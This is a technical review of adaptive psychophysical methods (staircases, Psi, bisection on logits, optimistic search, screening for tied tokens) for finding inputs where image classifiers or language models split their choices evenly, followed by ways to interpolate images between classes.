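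$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here s sets how far f typically is from zero, and ℓ sets how far along the series one choice affects the estimate of f. On a series from 0 to 1, a choice at 0.5 has almost no effect on the estimate at 0.7 if ℓ is 0.05, but a considerable effect if ℓ is 0.5.

After each choice, the program updates its estimate of f and picks a new input by a rule called an acquisition function. One such rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, works on the same principle as Psi and picks the input expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Level-set estimation picks inputs for which it is still unclear whether the probability is above or below a chosen value. Setting that value to one half targets the threshold directly.

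Without a fixed curve, the researcher has to choose a kernel, often with little basis for the choice. Bruin and colleagues cite evidence that this choice strongly affects accuracy. They also found that rules that select the most uncertain inputs tend to pick too many at the edges of the range, where the program has few neighbouring trials to learn from. These inputs reveal little about the interior.

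NEST replaces the Gaussian process with a small neural network that predicts the probability of a correct response and is retrained after every trial. Its acquisition function combines how steep the estimated function is at an input, how far the input is from earlier ones, how uncertain the prediction is, and how much a new answer would change the network. NEST chooses half of its inputs at random at first and 5% later on. It is meant for measuring human perception, but the procedure doesn't depend on who or what gives the answers.

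For a single series with a steadily rising curve, Psi or even QUEST is the simpler choice. Gaussian processes become worthwhile if the curve may cross one half more than once or the input has two or three dimensions.

### Early uses on image classifiers

Researchers tested neural networks at fixed levels well before language models became common. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) tested convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, on millions of rendered scenes and altered photographs. For each class of object, the software first found the view that the network scored highest. It then rotated, blurred or otherwise altered that view by set amounts and recorded the share of classes that the network still recognised.

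RichardWebster and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of alteration and smoothed the curve with a moving average over 15 levels instead of fitting a psychometric function. This shows where recognition starts to fail without assuming a shape for the curve, but it blurs any drop narrower than the window. Their classifiers had up to 1,000 possible answers, so 50% accuracy meant that the network recognised half the objects, not that it was undecided between two options.

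Leube, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations*, wanted to predict how well people see through different spectacle lenses without testing patients. They trained a small convolutional network to report which of eight directions the gap faced in Landolt rings, the C-shaped figures used in eye tests. They then used Best PEST, an adaptive procedure, to adjust the size of the gap between 1 and 80 pixels. The procedure assumed a slope of 2.0, a guess rate of 0.125 (one in eight) and a lapse rate of 0.02.

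Each run lasted 30 trials, and the size of the last ring was the estimate. Leube and colleagues averaged ten runs, so one measurement took 300 calls to the network. They compared the results with tests of 39 human eyes at several levels of blur. The network's acuity differed from the human average by a constant 0.20 logMAR, a factor of about 1.6 in the size of the smallest visible detail. After they corrected for this offset, the two agreed about as well as repeated clinical tests agree with each other.

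The study shows that a Bayesian-style procedure designed for patients can run on a network with hardly any change. A limitation for titration is that the network has only eight different pictures to answer at a given size and blur if only the direction of the gap varies. Repeating them adds no new information, and 50% correct means getting four of the eight right.

### Fixed grids and binary search on language models

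Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly use fixed grids, and examples of QUEST, Psi or QUEST+ running on one are hard to find. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes the share of "yes" answers at set contrasts and fits a Weibull curve, an S-shaped alternative to the logistic:

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

Here α is a contrast, not a mixing level. The curve reaches 63% at c = α, so the 50% point lies lower, at α(ln 2)^{1/β}.

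Other studies look for the price at which a model's decision changes. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models decided for a user whether to accept a sum of money for waiting 60 minutes. A comparison of evenly and logarithmically spaced grids suggests that the choice of grid can affect the result. For Mistral Large 3 and a user in Afghanistan, the values ranged from 12.3 to more than 25.

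*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) estimates the point of indifference without fitting a curve. Qwen3 chose between money now and a larger sum later, over a fixed grid of ratios between the two amounts. The study replaces the observed shares of "now" choices with a single step that has the same area under it, and takes the position of the step as the point of indifference. This requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but the grid must cover the whole change from one option to the other. Lapses also pull the estimate towards the middle of the grid.

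A fitted threshold can be an extrapolation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about whether to act, with the evidence for acting scored in whole steps. Across 21 models, the median share of "yes" answers was 13% at a score of −1, 40% at 0 and 43% at +1. In nine models the share stayed below one half at every score, so their thresholds are where the fitted curve would cross one half. A plain step predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve. Extrapolating need not be a problem for choice covariation, because a model that answers "yes" 40% of the time is already close enough to an even split.

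Some models do not produce an orderly curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later, over a grid of amounts and delays, and fitted a surface to the choices. For most models, the surface did not rise and fall steadily as theory predicts. Qwen3-8B came closest to the predicted pattern, because the extra payment needed for it to choose each option equally often grew with the delay. A grid reveals such irregularities, whereas QUEST would return a threshold despite them.

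*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) adapts the level to the model's answers. It took the 27 items of a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later, held the immediate sum and the delay fixed, and varied the later sum by binary search. Each answer halves the remaining range, so the maximum of 20 steps can narrow a range of $1,000 to about a tenth of a cent. If the model still prefers the immediate sum when the later one is 20 times as large, the study records that it found no boundary.

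Binary search suits a single prompt if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and its answer switches only once along the series. If each step used a new exemplar, one unusual answer could make the search discard the half of the range that contains the threshold, and no later answer could bring it back. A Bayesian update only lowers the probability of that half, so later answers can raise it again. Tyrell and Owens adapted binary search for human observers in 1988 and added precautions for a threshold that shifts during the test, but Treutwein finds that most of their reasoning lacks a theoretical foundation.

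## Which method needs the fewest model calls?

The number of calls depends mainly on whether the researcher can read the model's logits. With logits, the researcher can bring a single input very close to a logit difference of zero in about twelve calls. If the researcher sees only choices and draws a new exemplar for every call, even an ideal method needs about 22 calls to land reliably in the 30–70% range and about 100 for a standard error of five percentage points. Real methods need more, and how many more depends on the shape of the psychometric function.

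### Bisection when the logits are readable

Take an interpolation path that yields option B at α = 0 and option A at α = 1. Bisection finds the point where the logit difference crosses zero:

1. Run the model at both ends and check that the logit differences have opposite signs.
2. Run it at the midpoint.
3. If the logit difference there is positive, keep the lower half of the path. If it is negative, keep the upper half.
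4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the half that remains.

If the crossing is at 0.37, the first four midpoints are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, which place it between 0.3125 and 0.375. Ten midpoints narrow the interval to 1/1024 of the path.

Going further is rarely useful. On a path where the logit difference rises evenly from −20 to +20, 1/1024 of the path corresponds to 0.04 logits, which is less than the typical rounding difference of 0.084 in bfloat16. The search can often stop sooner if it uses the size of the logit difference to estimate where the crossing is. If the difference is −12 at one end and +8 at the other, a straight line between them crosses zero at 0.6, so 0.6 is a better point to try next than 0.5.

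A commercial model may return log probabilities instead of logits. These work equally well, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that only a fraction of public endpoints offer them. Bisection needs only the sign of the logit difference, so it can work without log probabilities if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

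If the path crosses zero three times, bisection still finds one crossing, but the researcher won't know there are others. Bisection cannot start if both ends of the path give the same answer.

### What logits add for a family of exemplars

Logits save fewer calls when the aim is an even split across many exemplars. In the small model used earlier, the logit difference rises by k per unit of evidence, and exemplars add noise with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging the logit differences of n exemplars locates the threshold with a standard error of σ/(k√n). Recording only the choices on the same exemplars makes the variance at least π/2 times as large, so the same precision takes at least about 57% more calls.

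Logit differences also remain informative far from the threshold, as long as they rise linearly with the input level. A researcher could show half the exemplars at a level that favours B and half at a level that favours A, then interpolate between the two average logit differences. Choices at those levels would be nearly unanimous, so they would reveal little about where the threshold is. An average logit difference of zero means an even split only if the exemplar noise is symmetric. If the noise is skewed, the researcher should look for the level where the median is zero.

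Bisecting one exemplar after another wastes calls when the goal is to estimate the family's threshold. Ten calls locate a single exemplar's crossing very precisely, but that crossing differs from the family's threshold by the exemplar's own noise, so it gives about as much information about the family as 1.6 choices on new exemplars at the threshold.

### The best case with choices only

The amount that one choice can reveal about the threshold μ has a standard measure, the Fisher information. For a logistic curve with slope β, a choice at level x provides

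$$I(x)=\frac{(\partial P/\partial\mu)^2}{P(1-P)}=\beta^2\,P(1-P)$$

where P is the probability of option A at that level. The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where the information is β²/4. A choice at a level with 90% A answers provides 36% as much, and one at 98% provides 8%. If all n choices were made exactly at the threshold, the total would be nβ²/4, and no method that is right on average can have a standard error below the inverse square root of this total:

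$$SE(\hat\mu)\ge\frac{2}{\beta\sqrt n}$$

This is the same limit that stochastic approximation approaches with an ideal step size. For titration, the error in the model's choices matters more than the error in the level. The logistic curve rises by β/4 per unit at the threshold, so the error in choice probability is

$$\frac{\beta}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

The slope cancels out, so the best possible standard error is 10 percentage points after 25 choices, 5 after 100 and 2.5 after 400, whatever the task and the model. A count of n choices at the threshold has the same standard error, so an ideal method loses no precision by not knowing the threshold in advance. Lapses that divide equally between the options also cancel out, because they flatten the curve and increase the threshold's standard error by the same factor.

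The formula also shows how many choices a fixed grid needs. If the levels are closely spaced and cover a range R that includes the whole rise of the curve, the average information per choice is β/R. The grid therefore needs βR/4 times as many choices as the best case. This ratio is about 0.55R/d, where d is the distance between the 25% and 75% points. For Gemma 3 on the contrast task, a grid from −0.40 to +0.40 needs about 4.4 times as many choices as the best case. For Qwen on the shape task, whose curve goes from 25% to 75% over only 0.021 of the path, a grid over the whole path needs about 26 times as many.

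### The price of assuming nothing about the curve

The bound holds for a logistic curve. Gretta and Price (2023) show in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that finding the threshold can take far more calls without an assumed shape. They consider n coins in a row, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before it, and look for a place in the row where the probability of heads is within ε of a target. For titration, each coin is a level, heads is option A and the target is one half.

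If every coin were certain to land one way, ordinary binary search would need log₂ n flips. With random coins and a small ε, the required number is approximately

$$\frac{\ln n}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,024 levels and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 1,390 calls. Accepting anything between 30% and 70% reduces it to about 84. Both figures leave out smaller terms that add calls.

The number is high because it must hold for the worst possible curve. Suppose the model chose A 45% of the time on one stretch of the path and 55% on the rest, with a sudden change between them. Each choice would be almost a coin toss and would give little evidence of which side of the change the level is on. Gretta and Price prove that no method can do much better on such curves. Most S-shaped curves are far easier to search, because choices away from the threshold are nearly unanimous, so each one works almost like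 a step of ordinary bisection. Gemma 3's 30–70% range covers about a tenth of the grid above, so three or four such steps would get close to that range.

The algorithm begins with equal weights on all the gaps between neighbouring levels. At each step, it tests the level that divides the total weight in half, then multiplies the weights by 1 + 2ε on the side the answer points to and by 1 − 2ε on the other side. With ε = 0.2, an A answer multiplies the weights below the tested level by 1.4 and those above it by 0.6. After many steps, a reasonable share of the visited gaps are good enough, so a simpler search among a few of them can find one.

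The simplest alternative is ordinary binary search with each level repeated until the majority is clear. In Gretta and Price's experiments with ε = 0.1, their algorithm needed fewer flips than this from about 1,000 coins upwards, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion coins. Two older algorithms, by Karp and Kleinberg (2007), have better theoretical limits than simple repetition but performed worse. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two would outperform simple repetition only with more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ coins.

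### Five procedures on four kinds of curve

*Model Based or Model Free?* (Audiffren and Bresciani, 2022) compared five adaptive procedures on simulated observers. Two, Psi and QUEST+, assume a particular curve. The other three were a staircase, a Gaussian-process method and Dichotomous Optimistic Search, which the next subsection explains. The observers followed four kinds of curve, each in a steep and a flat version. Two were the common logistic and Weibull curves. The third was the cumulative beta distribution, set to rise steeply at both ends of the range and slowly in the middle. The fourth was an irregular curve built from two powers of the distance to a fixed point.

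Each procedure had 50, 100 or 200 trials, and Audiffren and Bresciani ran every combination 100 times. Their yes/no setting corresponds to titration, because the target was 50% and the observers did not guess. These are the averages over all curves in that setting, on a stimulus range from 0 to 1:

| Procedure | Bias after 50 trials | Spread of estimates after 50 trials | Distance from a 50% split after 50 trials | After 100 | After 200 |
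|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Dichotomous Optimistic Search | 0.034 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Gaussian process | 0.087 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| QUEST+ | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| Psi | 0.118 | 0.080 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

The bias is the average difference between the estimated and true thresholds, without its sign. A procedure that misses by 0.1 in both directions equally often has a bias of zero, so the staircase's 0.026 does not mean that a typical run came that close. The distance from a 50% split is more useful for titration, since it measures how far the model's choices at the estimated level would be from even. (For the optimistic search at 50 trials the paper prints 0.95, which is impossible with a target of 0.5 and must be a misprint for 0.095.)

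The staircase did best with 50 trials but hardly improved after that, while the optimistic search kept improving. The staircase's steps were probably too coarse for more trials to help, and Audiffren and Bresciani note that a staircase needs suitable step sizes to perform best. For comparison, an ideal method on a logistic curve would have an average distance of about 0.4/√n, which is 0.056 after 50 trials and 0.028 after 200.

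Between 50 and 200 trials, the spread of Psi's estimates fell from 0.080 to 0.029, but their bias stayed at about 0.12. Most of the bias came from the beta curve and the irregular one, which were very different from the curve Psi assumed. On the logistic curve, Psi was as good as the optimistic search and the Gaussian process. The paper describes the assumed curve as Gaussian in one place and Weibull in another, but neither resembles the beta curve.

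The averages therefore depend on the mix of curves, half of which were unusual. Kumaran and colleagues found ordinary S-shaped curves for contrast, size and shape, so a researcher with a task like these has less reason to avoid Psi. Curves along a path between two photographs or prompts are less predictable.

For choice covariation, 50 staircase trials are good enough. They leave an average distance of 0.087, which corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41%. Using 150 more calls for the optimistic search would reduce the distance to 0.053, but this would save fewer than 20 trials in an experiment that needs 1,000 at an even split.

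### How Dichotomous Optimistic Search works

Audiffren introduced this search in *Dichotomous Optimistic Search to Quantify Human Perception* (2021). It uses ideas from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the hierarchical version, the options form a tree in which the whole range is the trunk, its two halves are the first branches, and each branch splits in half again. An "optimistic" rule judges an option by the best value still compatible with the data, so a few unlucky results do not rule it out.

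A simple search on the same principle starts by running new exemplars at the midpoint of the path. If the model chooses A on nine of the first ten, the threshold is very probably lower, because a model at an even split would give nine or more A answers only about 1% of the time. The search then moves to the midpoint of the lower half. If the model chooses A on six of ten, the threshold could be on either side, so the search keeps both halves open and runs more exemplars at the same level. Calls therefore accumulate near the threshold, where the decision is hard. A level that is still undecided after about 25 calls is probably close enough to the threshold to use.

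The published search assumes only that the curve does not fall and is reasonably smooth around the threshold. The user sets only the target share and the number of trials. Audiffren proved how fast the search converges, and Audiffren and Bresciani know of no similar guarantee for the other procedures. In *Quantifying Human Perception with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Audiffren reports that the search outperformed recent methods when the curve was not Gaussian. Audiffren's *Zooming Optimistic Optimization Method to solve the Threshold Estimation Problem* presents a later algorithm meant to converge faster and work well with few trials.

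The procedures that did best in these simulations estimate only the threshold. Browder, Letham and colleagues (2021) also found that, with several input dimensions, a sampling rule aimed at the threshold was substantially faster than rules that estimate the whole curve.

### When the curve rises and then falls

Psi's relatives did much better in the simulations in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026). The simulated observers judged which of two objects was closer, using the small difference between the images in the two eyes. The threshold was the difference at which they were correct 75% of the time. Chopin and colleagues tested six methods with 60, 90 and 120 trials, repeating each simulation 2,000 times.

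The most precise methods were Psi-marginal, here targeting only the threshold, and a version of it that also keeps re-centring its list of candidate thresholds. With 120 trials, the middle half of their estimates covered a range of about 15% of the true threshold. They were 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels and 1.6 times as precise as Psi. With 60 trials, they were as precise as Psi with 120. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, fixed levels would need about 13 times as many trials to be as precise.

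That comparison puts fixed levels at a disadvantage. It used only nine, spread between 1 and 3,000 arcseconds because the simulated thresholds varied so widely. Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that a normal experiment would place the levels closer to the likely threshold. The formula for grids above implies that a narrower range would have reduced the gap.

The main difference from Audiffren and Bresciani's study is that every method here assumed the correct family of curves. Psi had to estimate where the curve lay and how steep it was, but the observers' answers came from a curve of the form it assumed. In the earlier study, half the curves had a form that Psi could not represent. The two results are compatible, and together they show that Psi and its relatives save many calls when the assumed form is right but can settle on a wrong level when it isn't.

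Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers whose accuracy rises and then falls, as it can in real people who lose depth perception again when the difference between the two images becomes too large. All six methods failed when they assumed a curve that only rises. The median bias exceeded 4,000%, or an estimate more than 40 times the true threshold, and doubling the number of trials barely reduced it. This figure is a percentage of the true threshold, so observers with very small thresholds contribute most to it. But the cause is general, because a curve that only rises can fit errors at strong stimuli only with a higher threshold.

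The median bias for these observers dropped below 5% with every method when the formula included an extra parameter for the fall. With 120 trials, adding this parameter did not worsen the results of the best two methods, even for observers whose curves did not fall. Chopin and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for a fall by default.

The equivalent problem in titration is a path that crosses 50% more than once. Suppose a model answers B up to α = 0.2, A from there to 0.4, B again up to 0.8, and A from 0.8 on. A logistic curve fitted to evenly spaced levels puts the threshold at about 0.71, where this model always answers B. Staircases and bisection follow the choices step by step, and here they find real crossings. A staircase that starts at the bottom of the path settles at 0.2, one that starts at the top settles at 0.8, and bisection ends at 0.8.

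They still work because the two ends of the path give opposite answers. The staircase moves away from a crossing where A answers become rarer, such as the one at 0.4, but it cannot leave the path, so it ends up at a crossing where A answers become more common. In the depth task, however, accuracy falls back to chance at the far end, so nothing turns back a staircase on the falling part. Each error raises the level, which makes the next error more likely.

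### Scan the path first

A coarse scan shows which of these situations applies. Showing the model four exemplars at each of eleven evenly spaced levels takes 44 calls, which the researcher can send all at once. The results show whether the model gives opposite answers at the two ends, whether the curve crosses 50% more than once, and roughly how steep it is. The researcher can then set the step size of a staircase or choose the family of curves for a Bayesian method.

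Testing the ends of the path also catches a failure that titration would otherwise miss. A model that ignores the input and answers at random chooses A half the time at every level, so any level looks perfectly titrated. Chopin and colleagues counted how often each method mistook a random observer for one with a measurable threshold. When the methods allowed for a falling curve, this happened in more than half the simulations with fixed levels and in at least a fifth of those with Psi. The best two methods made the mistake about 4% of the time with 60 trials and almost never with 120. Random answers miss a target of 75% correct but hit a target of 50%, so with a 50% target the problem shows only at the ends of the path.

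Four exemplars are too few to judge a single level. A model that chooses A 90% of the time will give two or more B answers out of four at about one in 20 such levels. A surprising result therefore needs more exemplars at that level before the researcher concludes that the curve falls. The scan can also miss a reversal that fits between two neighbouring levels.

If the scan shows a single rise, about 25 more calls with shrinking steps or Psi-marginal should bring the family into the 30–70% range. Titration then takes about 70 calls in total, not counting the final check on 50 exemplars. That check can serve as the first trials of the measurement if the level does not change. Seventy calls is a modest addition to an experiment of 1,000 trials, but titrating forty questions separately would add 2,800 calls and make readable logits much more useful.

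### Finding borderline inputs instead of building them

A researcher can also skip the path and search many ready-made inputs for ones that are already borderline. Chauvin and colleagues do this to find prompts for their change-detection method. They call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens tie for first place on it.

Their procedure submits each candidate prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps the prompt if the first token of the output differs. They chose three by comparing costs. Suppose a share f of the candidates are perfectly tied between two tokens, and the rest always give the same output. A tied prompt gives m identical outputs with probability (1/2)^(m−1), so two draws detect half of the tied prompts, three detect 75% and four detect 87.5%. The expected number of draws for each tied prompt found is

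$$\frac4f,\qquad \frac4f-\frac23,\qquad \frac{4-1.25f}{0.875f}$$

for limits of two, three and four draws, stopping as soon as two outputs differ. Four is best only if more than 75% of candidates are tied. If 1% are tied, the three numbers are 400, 399.3 and about 456, so the third draw makes almost no difference to the cost. Its practical benefit is that it finds more tied prompts in a limited set of candidates. An uneven tie is easier to miss, since three draws detect a 90–10 split only 27% of the time.

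Chauvin and colleagues tested 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. That is 0.5% to 5.9% of the prompts, or one border input for every 51 to 571 draws if each prompt gets three draws. They also tested commercial endpoints with 1,000 prompts each. At temperature zero, 62% of the endpoints had at least one border input. (The main text gives the number of endpoints as 93, but an appendix lists 121 for this count.) A slightly higher temperature raised the share to about 80%, because random sampling then lets prompts with less exact ties qualify.

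Because the prompts are so short, finding five border inputs and recording their usual outputs cost less than half a cent per endpoint, despite the many calls. The method failed on 16 reasoning models whose reasoning could not be switched off, because they returned no visible text within a short output limit.

In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, because logits are continuous. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Which token the model outputs can then depend on how the server batches the request. To reproduce this on their own computers, Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with simulated traffic from other users.

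Border inputs of this kind have limited use for measuring choice covariation. The tie can be between any two tokens, but a researcher usually wants a tie between two particular answers to a question. Repeated runs on one border input differ only by rounding, which is too little variation to measure covariation. Different border inputs are unrelated prompts, so the evidence changes from one to the next. A researcher could still start from a border input and add noise inside the network.

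Screening is more useful when the researcher can read the model's logits and the pair of answers is fixed. The researcher runs a large set of questions through the model once and keeps those with a small logit difference. If the logit differences are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, about 4% of questions fall within 0.25 of zero, so finding each one takes about 25 calls. Bisection takes about half as many, but it requires a path for every question. Screening needs many more calls if the model strongly favours one answer.

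A family of exemplars needs different screening. The researcher words each question several ways and, if the model's answers to it differ, keeps all the wordings.

The table summarises the options. The calls for methods that use only choices refer to a family of exemplars unless it states otherwise.

| Method | Access needed | Calls | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection on one input | Logits, log probabilities or repeatable choices | 2 for the ends and 10 to reach 1/1024 of the path | Both ends give the same answer |
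| Averaging logit differences over a family | Logits or log probabilities | About 64 for a standard error of 5 points in the split | Exemplar noise is skewed, or the logit difference does not rise in a straight line |
| Staircase with fixed steps | Choices | About 50 for an average distance of 9 points from an even split, with little gain after that | Steps are too large or too small for the slope |
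| Staircase with shrinking steps | Choices | About 22 to reach the 30–70% range, at best | The first step is too small, or early answers are unusual |
| Dichotomous Optimistic Search | Choices | 100 for an average distance of 7 points, 200 for 5 | The curve falls somewhere on the path |
| Psi-marginal | Choices | 60 to 120 in simulations | The assumed family of curves is wrong |
| Fixed grid and fitted curve | Choices | 4.4 times the best case for Gemma 3's contrast curve, 26 times for Qwen's shape curve | Levels are too far apart, or the fitted curve has the wrong form |
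| Noisy binary search | Choices | At least 84 to reach the 30–70% range among 1,024 levels in the worst case | The curve falls somewhere on the path |
| Screening for tied tokens | Choices at the lowest temperature | 51 to 571 for each single input on small open-weight models | The model reasons before answering, or the tie is between the wrong tokens |
| Screening by logit difference | Logits or log probabilities | About 25 for each single input in the example above | The model strongly favours one answer |

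## How can an image be moved gradually from one class to another?

Staircases, bisection and fitted curves all need a series of images that leads from one answer to the other. A researcher can build one by changing a physical quantity, by blending the pixels of two images, or by blending the inputs of a program that generates images. The choice affects which features change along the path, and so which ones a later analysis can find.

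### Changing a physical quantity

In the contrast task, the input level is part of the recipe for the picture. Let m be the mean grey, and n_L and n_R the noise patterns of the two patches, each averaging zero. At level Δ the patches are

$$x_L=m+\left(0.28-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)n_L,\qquad x_R=m+\left(0.28+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)n_R$$

Only the strength of the noise changes along this path. Psychologists have long used series that vary a single quantity in this way. In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) mention synthetic syllables running from "ba" to "da", colours from blue to green, and rectangles that vary in brightness or size. The method requires a measurable quantity that separates the two answers, and no such quantity can be varied to turn an image of a dog into one of a cat.

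### Blending pixels

Any two pictures of the same size can be the ends of a path if the researcher averages them pixel by pixel:

$$x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,x_0+\alpha\,x_1$$

Pixel blending takes a weighted average of two pictures, with weight α on the second and 1 − α on the first. A pixel with a value of 0.2 in the first picture and 0.8 in the second has a value of 0.35 at α = 0.25. Halfway between a dog and a cat, the result looks like a double exposure, with both animals faintly visible rather than one animal with intermediate features. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal rejected pixel blending for this reason when they built series of handwritten digits.

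A blend can also end up in a third class. Researchers studied this problem in Mixup, a training method that adds blended pictures to the training data and blends their labels in the same proportion. *GenLabel* (2022) describes "manifold intrusion" as a blend of two classes that coincides with a real example of a third. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, proved a lower bound on the probability that a blend's true class differs from the one its blended label implies:

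$$P(\text{wrong label})\ \ge\ \frac{\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)}{R}\,W$$

Here W is the distance between the two classes and R is the largest distance between any two inputs. If W is 0.4 times R, the probability is at least 4% at α = 0.1 and at least 20% at α = 0.5. The bound is highest in the middle of the path, where a researcher is most likely to look for the threshold.

Blends may seldom land among real images of a third class. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how close blends came to other classes inside a network trained on small photographs. The distance was about the same for several blending methods, and the paper suggests that most blends fall into empty space, because real images occupy only a tiny part of the space. But a classifier still assigns every empty point to some class, which may be a third one.

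### DeepDIG

An early method for reducing this problem was to blend pictures that already lie close to the boundary. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, called their version DeepDIG. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. For a source class and a target class, such as "automobile" and "bird", it works as follows:

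1. Train an autoencoder A to copy source pictures with small changes that make the classifier answer "bird".
2. Train a second autoencoder to copy those copies, with changes that make the classifier answer "automobile" again.
3. Bisect the pixel path between the two copies until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. Stop and record a failure if a midpoint falls in a third class.

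The first autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert x-A(x)\rVert^2+w\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(A(x)),\,t\big)$$

summed over the source pictures. The first term keeps the copy close to the original. The second is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output f and the target class t, which is large until the classifier answers t. Karimi and colleagues set the weight w to 0.8.

They compared DeepDIG with bisection between ordinary training pictures, which they paired either at random or by choosing the nearest picture across the boundary, as measured in the classifier's last hidden layer. The table shows how often each search succeeded for two networks per data set:

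| Data set and classes | Random pairs | Nearest pairs | DeepDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 2 | 79%, 48% | 86%, 23% | 99%, 99% |
| Clothing, trousers and pullovers | 16%, 31% | 33%, 8% | 99%, 93% |
| Small photographs, cars and birds | 12%, 14% | 14%, 38% | 71%, 74% |

Karimi and colleagues attribute DeepDIG's success to its endpoints, which are close enough to the boundary that the search is less likely to enter a third class. Using similar images as endpoints instead did not reliably help, since the nearest pairs did better than random pairs in four networks but worse in two.

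DeepDIG is poorly suited to choice covariation because it tunes each picture separately, which removes the differences between exemplars that the method needs.

### Interpolating latent codes

A generative model G turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into a picture. Blending two codes instead of two pictures gives

$$x(\alpha)=G\big((1-\alpha)\,z_0+\alpha\,z_1\big)$$

In a well-trained model, nearby codes produce similar pictures, and the code halfway between the codes of two digits usually produces a single digit of intermediate shape. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal built their series of digits with an autoencoder, whose first half computes the code of an existing picture and whose second half serves as G.

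For dogs and cats, one study used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by competing with a second network that tells real pictures from generated ones. The study generated a circle of 28 pictures that changed gradually from a dog to a cat, to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first dog. It then showed the pictures to a network that classified about 95% of dog and cat photographs correctly, and measured how much each layer's activity changed from one picture to the next.

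In the last hidden layer, activity changed almost only at the boundary between dog and cat. In the first layers, it followed the differences between the pictures, and the largest change came where a tongue appeared, which had no effect on the upper layers. A feature can therefore change a great deal along a path without affecting the decision. The stretches from dog to dog and from cat to cat help identify such features, because the class stays the same there. Choice covariation also gives some protection against them, because it compares pictures made at the same α.

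### Linear and spherical interpolation

The formula above is linear interpolation, which produces codes unlike those the generator met in training. Many generators learn from codes whose d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. The length of such a code, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, is nearly always close to √d. If z₀ and z₁ are two independent codes, each number in their mixture has a variance of

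$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$$

which falls to one half at the midpoint. The typical length falls with it, from √d to √(d/2). With 100 numbers, it drops from about 10 to about 7, which is more than four standard deviations below normal, as *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) points out. The paper shows that the pictures in the middle of such paths tend to be weak, and recommends spherical interpolation instead:

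$$z(\alpha)=\frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

where θ is the angle between the two codes. If they have the same length, the path follows an arc of constant length instead of cutting straight across. For z₀ = (1, 0) and z₁ = (0, 1), the linear midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71, and the spherical midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), with a length of 1. Independent codes with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, as in this example.

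Spherical interpolation preserves the distribution of the codes only approximately, but *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that the mismatch vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. If the codes are independent and normal, dividing their linear mixture by the square root of the variance above preserves the distribution exactly. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) proposes a method that also works for other distributions and for mixtures of more than two codes.

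A simpler correction is to rescale the linear mixture to the right length. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) point out in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* that this gives the same arc as spherical interpolation but moves along it unevenly, with larger steps near the centre. For perpendicular codes, the picture at α = 0.30 on the rescaled path appears at α = 0.26 on the spherical path. Titration works with either method, but a threshold's α cannot be compared between them because the same picture can have a different α in each.

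### Interpolating text embeddings

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps until a picture remains. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion steers these steps with an embedding, a set of numbers that a text encoder computes from the prompt. If e₀ is the embedding of "a duck" and e₁ that of "a rabbit", the path is

$$x(\alpha,\xi)=D\big((1-\alpha)\,e_0+\alpha\,e_1,\ \xi\big)$$

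where D is the diffusion model and ξ is the starting noise, which a number called the seed determines. Each new seed gives a new picture at the same α, so a researcher can produce as many candidate exemplars as needed. A pixel path between two photographs gives only one picture per level.

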